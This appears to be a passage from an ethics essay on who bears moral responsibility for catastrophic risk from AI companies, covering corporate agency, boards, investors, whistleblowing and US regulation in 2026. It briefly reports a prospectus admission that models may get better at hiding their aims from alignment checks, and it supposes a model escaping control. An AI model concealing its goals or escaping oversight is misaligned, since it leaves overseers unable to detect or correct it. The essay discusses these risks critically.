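If the directors vote on the launch itself, they reject it by two to one. If they vote on each condition and act on the results, they launch the model, although two of the three think they shouldn't. A board may still prefer to vote on the conditions, because it has to give reasons for its decisions and keep them consistent. List and Pettit conclude that a company's judgements aren't simply its members' judgements added together. They think a company is responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand the reasons on each side and controls which option it takes.

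Manuel Velasquez argues in "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do" (1983) that only the people in a company can be responsible for what it does. He thinks people are responsible for an act only if they intended it and carried it out with their own bodies. A company has no mind or body, so people do everything it seems to do. He also argues that blaming the company lets the guilty escape blame, and that punishing it hurts employees and stockholders who did nothing wrong.

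Velasquez could say that Ben and Carla are to blame for the launch, because both thought it was dangerous and together they could have stopped it. That seems right, but List and Pettit can agree, because they want to hold the company responsible as well as its members.

Pettit's main worry is that sometimes no individual has done anything bad enough to account for the harm. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company. The company's trial for manslaughter collapsed because English law then required proof that at least one senior manager was personally guilty. Holding the company responsible fills this gap in responsibility. The company can also change its rules and compensate victims, which an individual crew member can't do.

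Extinction would leave no company to punish. Placani and Broadhead distinguish responsibility for avoiding a risk from responsibility for what happens if nobody avoids it. Only the first kind can help when the risk is extinction, so particular people must know beforehand that preventing it is their job.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the phrase "the problem of many hands" for cases in which so many people contribute to a decision that nobody seems responsible for it. A large AI company has thousands of employees, with separate teams to collect training data, test the model, and sell it. Each employee could truthfully say that the model would have been much the same without them.

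AI is making the problem worse by doing some of the work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock market listing, in which the company told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If a model introduced a flaw in work that no employee had read, Velasquez would have to look for the person who let the model work unsupervised.

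A person's blame doesn't shrink just because others share it. If ten managers all knew a release was dangerous, and any one of them could have stopped it, each may be fully to blame. When nobody has that much power or knowledge, a company can create a position that comes with both. Since 2016, British banks have had to make named senior managers responsible for particular areas, and regulators can penalise a manager who doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. An AI company could similarly name one person who must approve each training run and has the authority to stop it.

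### Founders, directors and investors

Founders who keep control of their company can't easily excuse themselves by saying that many people were involved. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The founders lose this control only if fewer than three of them remain in the arrangement for 90 consecutive days, and then only after another 450 days. Because they have so much power, they owe the public more than anyone else at the company does, including a readiness to stop development when stopping is expensive.

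Directors sometimes also excuse themselves by saying they owe a duty to stockholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that stockholders normally elect directors, can remove them and can hold them legally accountable. But courts give directors wide freedom to decide what is good for a company in the long run, and a catastrophe would be bad for stockholders too. Directors also have a duty to watch for the main dangers in their business. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a stockholder's lawsuit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, because there was reason to think they had no system for monitoring food safety before a listeria outbreak killed three people.

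Even if the law did require directors to maximise profit, that wouldn't justify endangering strangers. Kenneth Goodpaster pointed out in 1991 that investors can't give managers a moral permission that the investors themselves lack. If investors may not risk strangers' lives, they may not pay managers to do it for them.

Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of profit on its decisions. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may consider a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, as well as profit, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Five trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of its board. OpenAI has also made its business a public benefit corporation, under a non-profit foundation.

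These structures allow directors to put safety ahead of profit, but they don't ensure that they will. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public purpose, so other people exposed to the risk can't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. He also reads Anthropic as claiming in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones, which suggests that commercial pressure remains strong.

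Formal power may also fail when a board tries to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The episode shows that employees who act together can overrule their directors, and they could do the same to stop a dangerous project. It doesn't prove that every such board would lose, because this one had given the public little explanation.

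Investors have less say but still contribute to the risk. Buying newly issued shares gives the company money to spend, while buying shares from another investor mostly doesn't. Large investors can ask to see safety evidence before they invest, and should refuse to invest if the company won't show it. Small investors can't get that evidence, but they can decline to profit from a risk they think is unjustified.

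### Reducing harm from within

A person is complicit in a wrong that someone else commits if she knowingly contributes to it. If developing dangerous AI is justified, its engineers have nothing to be complicit in. If it isn't, a safety researcher may contribute to the wrong by making the product easier to sell or by letting the company benefit from her reputation.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that complicity can be the best choice. They discuss aid workers in the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, where leaders of the genocide had taken control and were diverting supplies. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other sections stayed for a time because people in the camps needed doctors. Lepora and Goodin think those who stay may be right to do so but still bear some responsibility for the wrong. How much responsibility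 they bear depends on how bad the wrong is, what they know, how far their work contributes to it and whether they share the wrongdoers' aims.

The defence works for a safety researcher only if she makes the company safer. It is plausible for testers whose results can stop a launch, as OpenAI's internal tests did with GPT-6.1 Astra. It is weaker for a researcher whose warnings go unread, and weaker still for an engineer whose whole job is to make models more powerful. That engineer would have to show that the company's success lowers the total risk, which is much harder to know than whether one safeguard works.

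Employees can't justify staying just because their work probably does good, since it may still raise the risk of extinction on average. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 75% chance that her work lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and a 25% chance that it raises the risk by 0.004 points by helping the company sell more powerful models. On average, she raises the risk by 0.00025 points, which amounts to 20,000 expected deaths. People who stay should therefore decide in advance what evidence would make them leave, before their salary and friendships make every new warning seem tolerable.

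Employees' consciences are also an unreliable safeguard for everyone else, because a sincere employee can be wrong about what the rest of humanity should risk. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many people in AI companies are utilitarians who might risk human extinction for the sake of vast numbers of happy AIs, and calls their influence an "insider threat". Its evidence is thin, because it relies heavily on one researcher's estimates and on personal ties between prominent people.

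### Speaking up, refusing and resigning

In 1981 the philosopher Richard De George proposed that engineers may go public about a product if it threatens serious harm, they have told their superior, and they have tried the other channels inside the company. In his view, they must go public if they also have evidence that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will help.

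These conditions put the strongest duty on the people who run the tests, since they have the evidence. An engineer whose only grounds are the general argument for doom has no secret to reveal, though he may still refuse to work on a system he thinks too dangerous. De George's second and third conditions also need an exception for emergencies, such as when a model might escape before a committee can act.

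Speaking up inside a company can fail even when the evidence is good. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the rocket maker Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals leak. A senior manager told the head of engineering to think like a manager. The company withdrew its objection, and all seven people aboard died when a seal failed.

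Some AI researchers have spoken out after leaving their companies. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, called the race to human-level AI a very risky gamble. That April, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to let them oppose a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control of the company. OpenAI said in May that the non-profit would stay in charge, but it had also been talking to two state attorneys general, so it is unclear how much the former employees contributed to the decision. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and, according to NDTV, left before his shares vested, so his warning is hard to dismiss as self-interested.

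Others have spoken out without leaving. Evan Hubinger publicly supported Coxon while keeping his job at Anthropic, and more than 1,200 employees signed the July letter asking for ways to slow down. A joint letter has an advantage over a resignation because a company can replace one researcher more easily than hundreds. But people who sign a letter and carry on as before have done only part of what they could.

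Employees can reasonably ask for protection before they take such risks. California's AI law shields some staff who report catastrophic dangers. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect AI company employees who disclose problems.

### Candour or evidence of recklessness?

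Leaders who publicly say there is a serious chance of catastrophe and then continue developing AI are easier to accuse of recklessness. Amodei is the best-known example, and his company, Anthropic, warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan found that Anthropic also admitted there that it may become less able to measure whether its models are aligned as they get better at hiding their aims, and that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

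David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Having admitted this, Anthropic cannot plead ignorance, but it is reckless only if going ahead is unjustified.

An executive who privately believed in a 10% risk of catastrophe and publicly denied it would be at least as reckless as one who admitted it, and dishonest too. If critics treated every admission as evidence of guilt, executives would learn to keep quiet, and the public would lose information it needs. So it makes more sense to welcome the candour and judge the leaders by what they do next.

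Disclosing a risk doesn't give a company permission to impose it, though. A driver who warns his passengers that the brakes may fail gives them a chance to get out, but does nothing for the people crossing the road. A prospectus similarly warns investors, who can choose whether to buy shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus written for the public. This would be an improvement if it explained what the company would do about each danger and when it would stop.

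### Is obeying the law enough?

The *Titanic* carried 20 lifeboats, and British rules required only 16 for a ship of its size. The 20 boats had room for only about half of the people aboard. Officials had written the rules for much smaller ships. A company that builds something new often knows about dangers before legislators do, so it can't assume that whatever the law permits is safe.

The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI safety in late 2026. Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July, after California and New York passed similar laws (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires independent auditors to examine frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Auditors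 can discover that a company has broken its own rules, but they can't check whether the remaining risk is too high because nobody has set a limit for it.

Congress might prevent other states from following Illinois. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In November one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Industry representatives want one national standard because conflicting state laws are expensive to follow, which is a fair reason to make the rules uniform but not to weaken them.

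At the national level, companies have mainly made promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the accord's four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The layers assign responsibility to particular people, which helps with the problem of many hands.

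The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own examiner. Enron paid its auditor $52 million in 2000, and the auditor approved accounts that hid enormous debts. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will only "aim" to meet by the January date.

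The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has powers that the accord lacks. News that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies broke the day after the accord was signed (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). In October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The day before news of the subpoenas broke, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

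An investigation isn't a finding of wrongdoing, but the FTC's legal test for unfairness is close to the moral one. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. People can't avoid a risk of extinction, but the test covers only injury to consumers, so it is a poor fit for people who never use the product.
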